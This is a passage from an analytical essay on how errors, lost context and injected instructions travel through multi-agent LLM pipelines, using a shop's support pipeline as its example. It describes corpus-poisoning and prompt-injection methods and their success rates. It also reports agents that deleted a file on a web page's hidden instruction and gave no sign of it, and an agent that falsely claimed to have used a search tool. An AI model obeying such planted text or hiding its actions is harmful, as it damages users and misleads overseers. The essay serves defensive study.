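|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 1 to 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.020 | Yes | 82.3% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | Yes | 100.0% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 98.2% |

The links back were drawn at random, and the range in the table assumes that at least one was drawn. On that assumption, the test reverses the two chains, indicating growth only for the one where the codeword spread less. The value of β also differs widely between arrangements, so it is not a fixed property of the model the agents run on. Because a codeword has no meaning in the task, copying it shows that text travels between agents, but not that an agent would rely on a false claim.

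Xie and colleagues also tested a false claim that was relevant to the task. They put an outdated notice about a data source's move into the system-level instructions of the entry agent, which is the first role in a chain. The final share of infected agents was 89.2% in LangChain and 100% in MetaGPT, which are both chains, and 100% in two star and two mesh frameworks. These figures are probably higher than an ordinary mistake would produce, since models learn to prioritize system instructions.

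When the false claim was instead inserted plainly as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in at most 3.3% of LangChain runs and between 5.0% and 46.7% of MetaGPT runs, depending on the task. When the researchers phrased it to look like a normal part of the work, it corrupted the result in 85% to 100% of LangChain runs and about 77% to 100% of MetaGPT runs. The connections between steps, which were the same in both cases, determine where an error can go, but whether it spreads depends heavily on how plausible it looks.

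How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In LangGraph, a star framework, an error planted at the centre infected every agent, while one planted at a worker infected 9.7% of them. In the support pipeline, a wrong choice in step 1 can affect both the lookup and the reply, but an error in step 3 affects only the reply. Early errors are also more work to undo, because more output can build on them before they are corrected. In a test of intervention times, a correction at message 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated output, and one at message 6 came after 3.9. As a remedy, the paper proposes a layer that checks claims as they pass between agents.

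### The figure of 17.2

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be multiples of the single agent's failure rate, because the single agent in the study failed 53.4% of the time on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 100%.

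The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. In the independent design, agents work in parallel, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results. The other two designs let agents debate each other, with or without a coordinator. The factors can't be applied to sequential pipelines, because none of the five designs is one.

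The amplification factor is an estimate of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each run's records. It is 1.0 by definition for the single agent. Kim and colleagues also define a ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average results imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents, which failed 63.0% of the time, and 1.01 for centralized ones, which failed 53.7% of the time. In their statistical model of performance, the amplification factor had no significant effect once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

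Checking seemed to help, but much less than the headline numbers would lead one to expect. Designs in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than the single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more.

The results on PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, are the most relevant to sequential work because each action depends on the one before. The single agent succeeded in 56.8% of cases and the multi-agent designs in 17.0% to 34.6%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the material and crafted the object. The centralized system used separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the object, although only the crafting was necessary. All the designs had the same token budget, so the extra messages between agents left fewer tokens for the task. This is a reason not to split a task into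 more steps than it needs, but it doesn't show how often an error goes uncorrected from one step to the next.

### Failures in practice

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced the best-known catalogue of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 records of runs without a list of expected failures. This produced 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results. A model then labelled 1,642 records from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed well with the experts' (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Most of them ran on GPT-4o or models of a similar age, so current systems may fail less often and in different ways.

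The most common failure in the design group was repeating a completed step, at 15.7%. Failing to recognise that the task was finished accounted for 12.4%, and disobeying the task's requirements for 11.8%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) also lists shares for the other groups, including 9.1% for incorrect verification, 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification, 6.2% for stopping too early and 0.8% for withholding information from another agent. It presents them as results from its own runs, but its figures for the design group are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so the list may reproduce theirs.

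A fixed sequence removes some of these failures. In the support pipeline, code decides which step runs next and when the run ends, so no model can repeat a step, miss the end or stop early. The shares for those three types add up to 34.3%. A model can still disobey requirements, fail to ask a necessary question or check work incorrectly, because these failures happen inside a step. A small change in structure can also help. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, one agent could end the conversation without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Cemri and colleagues report a 9.4% increase in task success after they gave the chief executive the final say.

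MAST covers only part of what goes wrong when people build such systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from the software platform GitHub and found that 63% were of types that have no counterpart in MAST. The paper also inspected 50 cases individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. MAST does draw finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

It also matters whether code can detect an error. In one system that *MASLab* (2025) examined, output in the wrong format caused between 22% and 57% of the incorrect results, depending on the dataset. Code can detect a format error at the handoff and stop or retry, but a wrong answer in the right format passes to the next step. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without an explicit error signal.

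*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that had to estimate a probability. Every step produced the kind of output that the next one expected, but the early steps supplied weak evidence, and the later steps turned it into a confident estimate without checking the evidence.

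## What is lost when one step hands over to the next

A pipeline can give a wrong answer even when every step follows its instructions. Suppose a two-step pipeline receives this problem: a baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and 4 fewer than three times as many on Tuesday, so how many does she sell in total? The programmer has told step 1 to list the numbers and the question, and it writes "12, 4, 3; total loaves sold". Step 2 reads only that list, so it may add the numbers and get 19. The right answer is 44, but step 2 cannot work that out, however capable its model is, because step 1 left out how the numbers relate.

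Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the general principle. Let Y be the right answer, X the full text that a step reads, and M the message it writes from X. Then

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, or how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality. It holds because anyone who has X could write M from it and then answer in the same way as the next step, so the best possible answer from X is at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

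Models use text imperfectly, especially when it is long or cluttered, so a good short message can work better than the original. Tran and Kiela compared a single call with a sequential pipeline on questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning per question, the single call averaged 39.0% and the pipeline 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, the pipeline led by 36.4% to 29.0%, although Tran and Kiela say that neither design reasons usefully with so few.

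### Strict and re-grounded pipelines

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy pipelines lose at their handoffs. They ran each pipeline in two versions with the same model, steps and limit on output length. In the strict version, the first step reads the problem and every later step reads only the previous step's output. In the re-grounded version, every later step also receives the original problem. The decomposition tax is the re-grounded version's accuracy minus the strict version's.

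The tests covered 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each test used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, or MATH-500, a set of more advanced mathematics problems. The largest gap between the strict and re-grounded versions was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 in a four-step pipeline. The strict version solved 15.0% of the problems and the re-grounded version solved 55.5%. A single call that read the whole problem solved 79.5%.

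Bu and colleagues ran the same four-step pipeline with 20 of the models. The tax was statistically distinguishable from zero for 17 of them on MATH-500 and for 16 on GSM-Hard. It also appeared in newer models such as Gemma-4-12B, which solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in a single call but had a tax of 37.0 points.

Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the gap, but rarely all of it. The re-grounded four-step pipeline beat the single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons and was 12.0 points behind on average, even though some single calls ran out of tokens before they finished. Part of the remaining gap may come from how models use the messages they receive, since *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that they can have difficulty using even complete ones. On accuracy alone, there is no reason to split problems like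 these into steps.

The re-grounded prompts were also longer, which might have helped by itself. To check this on GSM-Hard, Bu and colleagues replaced all of the problem's words, or all but one, with blanks. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but accuracy was 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than in the strict version on the three models they tested. Showing half the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40%. Bu and colleagues had predicted that half the words would recover at least 30%, but this did not happen on any of the three models. Perhaps a single missing relationship is enough to make a problem unsolvable.

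The study ran no placebo test on MATH-500. It also did not test a strict pipeline that could use the extra tokens for more reasoning, which might remove some of the loss.

### What a step's instructions tell it to keep

The tax was much larger when the writing step was asked to pass on less. Bu and colleagues call an instruction condensing if it asks only for the quantities and the question, and preserving if it asks for a fuller restatement. The mean tax was 15.2 points in 76 tests with condensing instructions and 3.9 points in 42 tests with preserving ones.

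These averages also reflect other differences. The condensing steps wrote lists while the preserving steps wrote prose, and some condensing pipelines had an extra step. Bu and colleagues therefore varied the content and the format of one step's output separately in a three-step pipeline. The table gives the tax in points for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500.

| What the step must keep | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
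| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

When the output was a list, also asking for the relationships lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case. Across the nine models, leaving out the relationships added an average of 6.3 points to the tax, and using a list added 5.2. A single test of 200 problems has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

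The performance loss from the condensing list also depended on the exact wording of the prompts. In the three-step pipeline, removing the mathematical vocabulary from every prompt reduced the loss by 11.5 to 35.0 points on each of the seven models that had one. In a four-step pipeline, the loss remained on four of five models after the same change. It is therefore hard to say in general how much a condensing instruction lowers performance.

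### Where to re-ground

Bu and colleagues tested which later step should see the original problem again, using a pipeline in which the first step restated the problem, the second condensed it to a list, and the third solved it from the list. Showing the original problem to the solving step ("re-grounding" it) worked better than re-grounding the condensing step for all seven models on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, re-grounding only the condensing step lowered all seven models' scores by 0.5 to 7.0 points compared with no re-grounding. For gemma-3-12B, the loss was 2.5 points, while re-grounding only the solving step gained 23.5 points and re-grounding every step gained 25.0.

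This makes sense because the condensing step already had a full restatement of the problem, and its instructions still required it to drop the relationships. Only the solving step lacked them.

A handover sometimes falls short because the step that writes it lacks information about earlier steps. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents play small games with hidden rules. Each agent played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Normally, an agent wrote its note from the previous note and its own life. When it could also read the full record of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the games where each had lost most. Telling the writer to keep a ledger or revise the old note made little difference.

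Better instructions worked for Bu and colleagues because the writing step's input included the relationships. Liu's writers often had too little evidence to work out the rules, so instructions couldn't help them. In both studies, providing the original material to the step that lacked it helped.

### Failed predictions and limits

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompts alone which steps would need re-grounding. Their rule was that condensed input would hurt a step told to output only an expression, but not one told to reason. They recorded their predictions before testing the rule on two new pipelines. Of the four predictions that could distinguish it from a simpler rule, three were wrong and the fourth could not be scored. In one of the pipelines, re-grounding the reasoning step helped more than re-grounding the expression-only step on all four models. For gemma-3-12B,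 the gains were 46.0 and 9.0 points, respectively.

The prediction that the earlier of two steps after a lossy handoff would benefit more from re-grounding also failed. Bu and colleagues had originally registered seven main predictions for a different version of the project, which they withdrew without formally scoring. One was that pipelines with preserving instructions would have no tax, but Qwen3-4B lost 34.0 points on MATH-500 with such a pipeline. The advice to re-ground after the loss held up when tested, but an engineer who wants to know which step needs it has to re-ground one step at a time and compare the results.

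The results come from mathematics problems, fairly small models and hand-written pipelines. On LastLetter, a task without mathematics, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered only two models. The strict version withholds every earlier output except the last, whereas many real pipelines pass on more. Bu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues in which answering each subquestion in a separate context lowered question-answering scores by 3.8 points, though that comparison also changed the number of calls. The 40.5-point loss shows how bad a handoff can get, but most pipelines probably lose much less.

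### A formula for summaries of summaries

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models a different arrangement, in which many agents gather facts, others summarize them in one or more levels, and a single agent writes the answer. The yield, Y, is the expected number of facts that reach the answer.

Suppose that an agent reads b items and writes one summary, and that each item survives with probability

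r(b) = C · b^(−δ).

C is the chance that a single item survives when it has no competition, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as more items compete for space. If one agent reads all N facts, the expected number that survive is

N · C · N^(−δ) = C · N^(1−δ).

Now arrange the agents in k levels, with each agent reading b items, so that bᵏ = N. A fact has to survive k summaries, which happens with probability

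(C · b^(−δ))ᵏ = Cᵏ · (bᵏ)^(−δ) = Cᵏ · N^(−δ).

Multiplying by the N facts gives the formula

Y = Cᵏ · N^(1−δ).

With smaller batches, each summary is more likely to keep a given fact, but the fact has to pass through more summaries. These two effects cancel exactly, leaving one factor of C per level. Since C cannot exceed 1, adding levels never increases the yield.

To estimate C, He used records of a research agent's web searches. When a search returned only one result, the agent's next turn mentioned it 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571. The estimate of δ, 0.34, comes from how much less often the agent ever used a result that arrived when its context was already full. With 100 facts, these values give a yield of about 11.9 for one level and 6.8 for two.

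Each extra level also requires one agent to tell another what to look for, and the second agent may misread the brief. From the MAST failure data, He estimates that 93.9% of briefs are understood. The penalty for each extra level is then 0.571 × 0.939 = 0.536, and the yield with two levels falls to about 6.4.

C probably overstates the loss, because it counts a search result that the agent rightly ignored as a lost fact. *DRBench Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by using a list of items that a good report should cover. The final report did not fully cover 47.0% of the items that the retrieved material had fully covered. This is close to the 42.9% loss implied by C, but it measures the whole process from retrieval to report, while C covers a single turn.

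### Does depth protect the final context?

The argument for more levels is that they keep errors out of the context of the agent at the top. The other agents' contexts disappear when they finish, but the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so a false item in it can do harm until the end. If each item that enters this context is wrong with probability ε, the chance that it contains no errors is

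(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

With 100 facts and ε = 0.02, this is 13% for one level, where the top agent reads all 100, and 82% for two levels, where it reads ten summaries. Balancing this gain against the lost facts, He finds that two or three levels are best for typical tasks. Extra levels can also save money, because each agent rereads a shorter context. When a task has more than about 403 facts, two levels deliver more of them than one level does at equal cost.

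The protection depends on assuming that a summary of ten items is no more likely to be wrong than a single item. If instead a summary is wrong whenever any of its ten items is, each summary has a 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 probability of being free of errors, and the probability that all ten summaries are is 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the second level gives no protection. Real pipelines probably fall between these two cases, since agents correct some errors and pass on others. The formula also counts any error as total failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

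### Applying the formula to a three-step chain

A chain has no branches to combine, and the formula doesn't define what counts as an item in one. Suppose 100 facts pass through three steps, each of which rewrites the previous output. If the whole message counts as one item, each fact survives with probability 0.571³, and about 19 remain. If each fact counts as an item, the facts compete again at every step, and only about one remains. Because the result depends so much on this choice, the constants cannot predict how much a particular chain will lose.

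The loss may also differ between steps, which a single constant for every step would hide. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) studied a three-step pipeline that collected, evaluated and then classified texts, and measured how distinct the texts of different categories remained. The collector rewrote the texts with almost no loss of distinctness, while the evaluator reduced it by 10.3%.

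Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a model for chains that compares the loss at each handoff with the errors an LLM makes as its context grows. They tested it on ledgers of transactions with gpt-oss-20b, comparing a single conversation with a design that started a new conversation every five transactions and passed on a note with the balance and other details needed later. In the single conversation, the share of failed steps rose from 2.7% when the context was under 2,000 tokens to 70.7% when it was over 36,000. After 20 transactions, the design with notes had the right final balance in 64% of ledgers and the single conversation in 49%. After 100, the figures were 10% and 0%.

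The model predicted that handoffs would start to help at ten transactions, but Anchan and Sen never tested fewer than 20. Their estimate of the loss per handoff was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Still, the main condition is plausible: a handoff is more likely to help when it replaces a long context with a short, explicit record. A three-step chain that handles a short message would gain little from this.

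As in the formula, a step that sees only a rewritten message still cannot restore what the rewriting removed. Re-grounding avoids this by also passing the original text directly to the step, a connection that the trees in the formula don't have.

### The customer's message or a summary of it

In the support pipeline, step 3 is already re-grounded because it reads the customer's original message together with the retrieved text. Suppose the shop changes this to save tokens. Step 1 now writes a one-line summary along with its choice of lookup, and step 3 sees only the summary and the retrieved text.

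A customer writes that the coffee machine for her mother has arrived but her own grinder has not, and that the shop must not send another before Friday because nobody will be home. Step 1 summarizes this as "Grinder not delivered, customer would prefer Friday or later", which turns her requirement into a preference. Step 3 then offers a replacement on Thursday, the earliest date available.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) studied this kind of change in invented office tasks. One model call correctly found an obstacle, such as a missing approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full rules. In one test, the researchers replayed 64 handoffs, most of which understated the obstacle, and the third call chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When they added back a full description of the obstacle, including who could resolve it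 and what to do in the meantime, the rate fell to zero. When they instead told the third call to check for authorization, the rate fell to 1.6%, but the handoff was still wrong and could have misled any other step that read it.

Ordinary summaries probably fail much less often than this. Sun and colleagues deliberately created conditions, such as deadlines and repeated compression, that weaken obstacles, and the third call had instructions not to stop for mere caveats.

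For the shop, the simplest remedy is to give step 3 the customer's message again, which adds few tokens. If the conversation is too long for that, step 3 could receive the latest message in full and a summary of the earlier ones. Step 1 should write that summary from the whole conversation each time, with instructions to keep conditions and the relationships between facts. Code can copy order numbers and dates exactly.

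The shop cannot tell from the 40.5 points or the penalty of 0.536 how many replies the shorter version would spoil, but it can find out by running a few hundred past messages through both versions and comparing the replies. Security does not change the choice here, because the attacker writes reviews, not the customer's message. In a pipeline where the original text is untrusted, however, re-grounding would conflict with keeping that text away from later steps.

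## How an instruction hidden in a tool output reaches later steps

An injected instruction passes between steps in the same way as an ordinary mistake, but the attacker has tried to make it survive each handoff. Suppose the attacker reviews a coffee machine on the shop's website. Most of the review is ordinary praise, but in one sentence the attacker asks any language model reading it to give customers the attacker's phone number as the shop's repair line.

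### The path of one review

The website stores the review with thousands of others, and it has no effect until a customer asks about the machine and step 1 chooses product pages and reviews. Step 2 then has to pick a few texts from the whole collection. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, write the standard method as

R(q, D) = Topₖ {σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))}.

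Here q is the question, D is the collection and Dᵢ is one document in it. The encoder E turns each text into a list of numbers, σ scores how similar two such lists are, and the retriever R returns the k documents with the highest scores. The score depends only on how well the texts match, not on who wrote a document or whether it is true, so a review that mentions repairs can score as high as the shop's own repair page.

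Code then puts the k documents into step 3's context, next to the customer's question. If the hostile review is among them, the model may ignore the attacker's sentence and answer from the repair page. It may copy the sentence, for instance in a list of review quotations, or paraphrase it by reporting that one reviewer suggests a different number. It may also obey the sentence and present the attacker's number as the shop's. Only obeying gives the attacker what he wanted, but copying or paraphrasing the sentence also carries his text into the reply.

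*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents ignored most of the failed injections without openly rejecting them, so a shop that searches its logs for refusals would miss those attempts. The study also tested identical instructions in different parts of the agents' environments. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often when it was in a documentation file than in a code or data file. The pattern differed between agents, and the study included no fixed pipelines. But if step 3 behaves similarly, the same sentence might have more effect on a product page than in a review.

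An attack can also do damage without reaching its goal. In *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 320 attacks that look like evidence the task needs, such as a false condition that makes the agent take the wrong branch. They succeeded 28.8% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini. But the agent completed the user's task in only 38.4% of the attacked cases, compared with 92.5% without an attack. Successful attacks would explain only about half of that drop, even if every one of them also kept the agent from completing the user's task.

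### Poisoning a single retrieval

If a pipeline retrieves only once per question, an attacker's document must rank in the top k on that search to reach the model. Once it does, no second search can bring in a document that contradicts it. The attacker therefore has to write text that the retriever will select and that will also influence the model. Adding documents to a collection so that the retriever selects them for certain questions is called corpus poisoning. The planted documents can contain false claims, instructions or both.

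The best-known early attack, PoisonedRAG from 2024, split each planted passage into a part that matched the target question and a part that steered the answer. In the version Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker needed access to the retriever's internals to write the matching part. Someone who can only post reviews doesn't have that access, but the original paper also included a version for attackers without it, which used the target question itself as the matching part.

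Three later attacks, RAG Paradox (2025), AuthChain (2025) and RIPRAG (2026), also produce natural-looking documents without access to the retriever's internals. Depending on the attack, they exploit the retriever's observed preferences, known question-answer pairs, or chains of evidence with signs of authority. Other attacks affect more questions or are harder to detect, but still rely on inside knowledge. UniC-RAG (2025) targets many questions with a small set of planted texts. Phantom (2026) plants documents that the retriever selects only when a question contains a particular trigger, so ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal them.

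The shop's attacker is an outsider, but he can ask the assistant questions and see which reviews its answers use. He can also guess what customers will ask, because many of them have the same few problems. Tran and colleagues point out that many published attacks need inside access and may not work without it. Texts optimised for retrieval can also read unnaturally. An attack that controls the answer to one question tends to affect few others, so a hostile review about repairs would probably reach only customers who ask about them.

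### When another step reads the reply

Suppose the shop adds a model call after step 3. The new step reads the reply, writes a note for the customer's file and chooses between a phone call, a voucher and no follow-up. Code could label the review as a stranger's text in step 3's context. But if the reply copies a sentence from the review, that sentence reaches the new step looking like the pipeline's own work, with no record of where it came from. A filter that checks only retrieved documents would not examine it again.

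Some evidence suggests that models are less likely to resist an injected instruction when it comes from another agent. In a 2025 study by Lupinacci and colleagues, cited in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), models that resisted a direct injection carried out the same instruction when another agent sent it.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a web page contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. One agent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the information the user wanted. A second agent, assigned to verify the first, fetched the page itself, confirmed the information and carried out the same deletion. The coordinating agent adopted both responses, and the final answer didn't mention the missing file. A correct answer can therefore give no sign of what a step did while producing it. The run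 doesn't show that the instruction gained credibility by passing through the first agent, because the verifier read the hostile page directly.

Injected text can also take longer routes. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) found that, in attacks on the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, it passed through workspace files, memory and sub-agents' work before a harmful action occurred. The study kept only attacks with at least two steps, so it can't show how common such routes are. Known incidents have also become more complex. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts three stages in a 2023 attack that used poisoned web pages against Bing Chat, and five in the later Agent-Flayer attack, which spread through a pipeline.

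Many injected instructions don't survive the first handoff. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested instructions that told each agent to copy them into its next output. The first transfer was the main obstacle, and the copies that survived it were mostly word for word. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique code into each injection and recorded whether a model encountered, stored, passed on and acted on it. All the models encountered the code, but Claude removed the injections when summarizing. A summarizing step can therefore drop a hostile instruction, just as it can drop a customer's conditions.

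### The chance of harm

In the pipeline with the added step, the attacker might want the last model to choose a voucher. For that to happen, step 2 has to retrieve the review, step 3 has to relay the instruction, and the last model has to act on it. The probability is

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(relayed, if retrieved) × P(acted on, if relayed).

With assumed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.09, or nine in every 100 relevant questions. Halving any one of the three values halves the result.

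The formula is exact only if each factor is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose the shop's engineers test step 3 on ten hostile reviews that step 2 has retrieved, and it relays six. They then paste all ten straight into the last model's context, and it acts on five. Multiplying these rates gives 0.09 again. But the chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 if all five are among the six that step 3 relays, and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 if only one is. The separate tests give the same rates in both cases.

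A review that passes one step may be more or less likely to pass the next. One that reads like useful evidence may get past both models, especially if both steps use the same model. One that closely matches the question is more likely to be retrieved and to seem worth relaying. But wording optimised for the retriever may look odd to the model, and a paraphrase may keep the topic but remove the command.

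Published attack success rates often cover different parts of this product. Guo and colleagues put hostile text in places that their agents reliably read, so their rates largely leave out the first factor, the chance that the agent reads the text at all. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) includes that factor. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 60% of trials when the hostile text was in the first tool result, and in none when it was in the fourth or fifth. When the text was in the second result or later, the agent never reached it in 13 to 19 of every 20 trials, so the lower success rates don't show that the agent became more resistant.

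### Entering before or after the decision

The hostile review enters at step 2, after step 1 has chosen the lookup, so it cannot influence that choice. But if a customer pastes a suspicious email into her message and asks whether it is genuine, step 1 reads the email before choosing, and step 3 reads it again. The email could steer step 1 towards the customer's order record and also contain an instruction for step 3 to put her address into a link. That instruction would fail in a review, because when step 2 retrieves reviews, step 3 has no order record to take an address from.

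In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared early and late entry points for hostile instructions in a two-agent system. A planner divides the user's request into subtasks, and an executor carries them out with tools and reports back. The tasks involved banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. They added the hostile instructions to the planner's first input, the planner's message to the executor, or the executor's report. The table gives attack success rates.

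| Attacker's goal | Models | Planner's first input | Message to executor | Report to planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | GPT | 82.0% | 60.6% | 76.1% |
| Harmful action | Gemini | 88.6% | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| Privacy leak | GPT | 72.7% | 52.9% | 57.4% |

Attacks on the planner's first input worked best in every row. Dong and colleagues suggest that a misled planner distorts the whole task, while a misled executor usually spoils only one part. However, the last column also involves the planner, which reads the executor's report and may plan again. That column is the closest to an instruction hidden in a tool output, because the report includes the tools' results. The support pipeline has no such route back to step 1.

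The planner's position may explain only part of the difference. In the GPT system, the planner ran on GPT-5-mini and the executor on the smaller GPT-5-nano, while both Gemini agents ran on the same model. When the researchers put instructions to take harmful actions into an agent's system prompt, attacks on the GPT planner succeeded 84.4% of the time and attacks on the GPT executor 70.9%. With Gemini, both figures were 85.2%. Privacy-leak attacks on Gemini, however, still succeeded more often against the planner (76.8%) than against the executor (63.2%).

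These systems also carried out most of the harmful tasks when the researchers submitted them openly as user requests (85.0% for the GPT system and 83.5% for the Gemini system). Adding the same tasks to the planner's first input is not very different from asking openly. The attacker in this study could also write directly into internal messages or system prompts, so the rates don't account for how likely a hostile document is to get that far.

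### The ten-agent pipeline

Bappy and colleagues tested four attacks, each in three increasingly strong versions, on a longer pipeline of ten agents. They ran the pipeline on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. An orchestrator routes each task and a planner divides it up. Two researchers, an analyst and a coder work in parallel, and a reviewer and a critic check their output. A summarizer then writes the answer and a validator checks it.

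| Attack | Counts as a success if | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | the text crosses at least two handoffs without being flagged | 61–72% |
| False plans and review verdicts | the orchestrator accepts them without verification | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is complete | the pipeline's score for following its plan is below 0.5 | 81–86% |
| Impostor agents | later agents accept and forward their output | 76–78% |

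The paper calls instructions in retrieved content the most effective attack, but they had the lowest success rate of the four attacks. They may still have been the most harmful, because they caused the largest drop in accuracy from the 80% baseline. The success rates don't show which attack was most harmful, because success is defined differently for each one. An attack through retrieved content counts as successful if the text is relayed, even if no agent obeys it.

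The number of runs is also unclear. The paper reports 1,080 attack runs on 20 tasks, but multiplying 20 tasks by three versions, four attacks and three models gives 720. Thirty tasks would give 1,080 and would also fit the 90 reported runs without an attack.

Retrieved instructions and false plans travelled four to six hops through the pipeline. False completion signals travelled fewer than two, because they ended the work early. The pipeline rarely recovered from a successful attack, even though it included three agents whose job was to check the others' work. Its recovery rate was below 10% for retrieved instructions and false completion signals with all three models. Its highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against impostor agents.

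### Structure and model

From these results, Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is a property of the pipeline's structure and that the choice of model has only a marginal effect. They say that models differ by at most 7 percentage points for retrieved instructions, while that attack and false completion signals differ by 25 points. But the reported range for retrieved instructions, 61% to 72%, spans 11 points. The 25-point difference is the largest that the ranges allow, and would require the same model to have the lowest rate for retrieved instructions and the highest for false completion signals. For a model with a 72% rate for retrieved instructions, the difference could be at most 14 points.

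Even if the figures were correct, this comparison would not test the claim, because every run used the same pipeline. The differences between attacks come from what the attacker wrote, where that text entered the pipeline and how the study defined success. To measure the effect of structure, the researchers would have to run the same attacks with the same models through pipelines with different structures.

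The paper also argues formally that changing the model would not change an attack's probability of success, but this probability does depend on the model, because models write the messages. If step 3 drops a hostile sentence, the next step receives a different message. The paper reaches its conclusion by defining success as the probability that a message violates a check that the pipeline fails to enforce, a formula with no term for the model. Its own results vary between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust of the three under every attack.

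Other studies found larger differences between models. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, GPT-4o-mini followed 60% of the instructions in the first tool result, while Claude Haiku followed none in the same agent loop. Claude Haiku called no tools in nine of its 20 trials, so it never received the instruction, and it did not follow the instruction in the other 11. The updated summary of *Kill-Chain Canaries* makes the more cautious claim that resilience depends on design choices "rather than model identity alone".

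Structure also matters. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an error spread much further when it started at the centre of a star-shaped network than when it started at one of the workers. The connections determine which steps hostile text can reach, and the model strongly affects whether the text has any effect there. The ten-agent study does not show whether the connections or the model have the larger effect.

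Bappy and colleagues also looked for signs of these weaknesses in 147 recorded runs without an attacker, taken from TRAIL, a set of annotated records from two benchmarks. They assigned 452 of the 836 labelled errors to their four types of attack. Their example for retrieved instructions is an agent that falsely claimed to have used a search agent. This is an ordinary fabrication that no outside text caused. An attacker might be able to trigger the same failure, but the record doesn't show this.

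The match is weaker still for impostor agents. The researchers found this pattern in 83.9% of the runs on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, although they say those runs used only one agent. In many runs, they observed an agent repeating a failed tool call without checking that the same service answered. All 147 runs had received a perfect score for security in TRAIL. The researchers take this as proof that existing evaluations can't detect the weaknesses, but the simpler explanation is that nobody had attacked these runs.

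### Fourteen attacks on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, list 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system and test each one. Their system analyses financial documents and has an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They wrote 50 hostile inputs for each attack and counted an attack as successful if the agent did something outside its permitted role.

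| Where the hostile text enters | Number of attacks | Average success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 16–22% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 38–48% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 26–36% |
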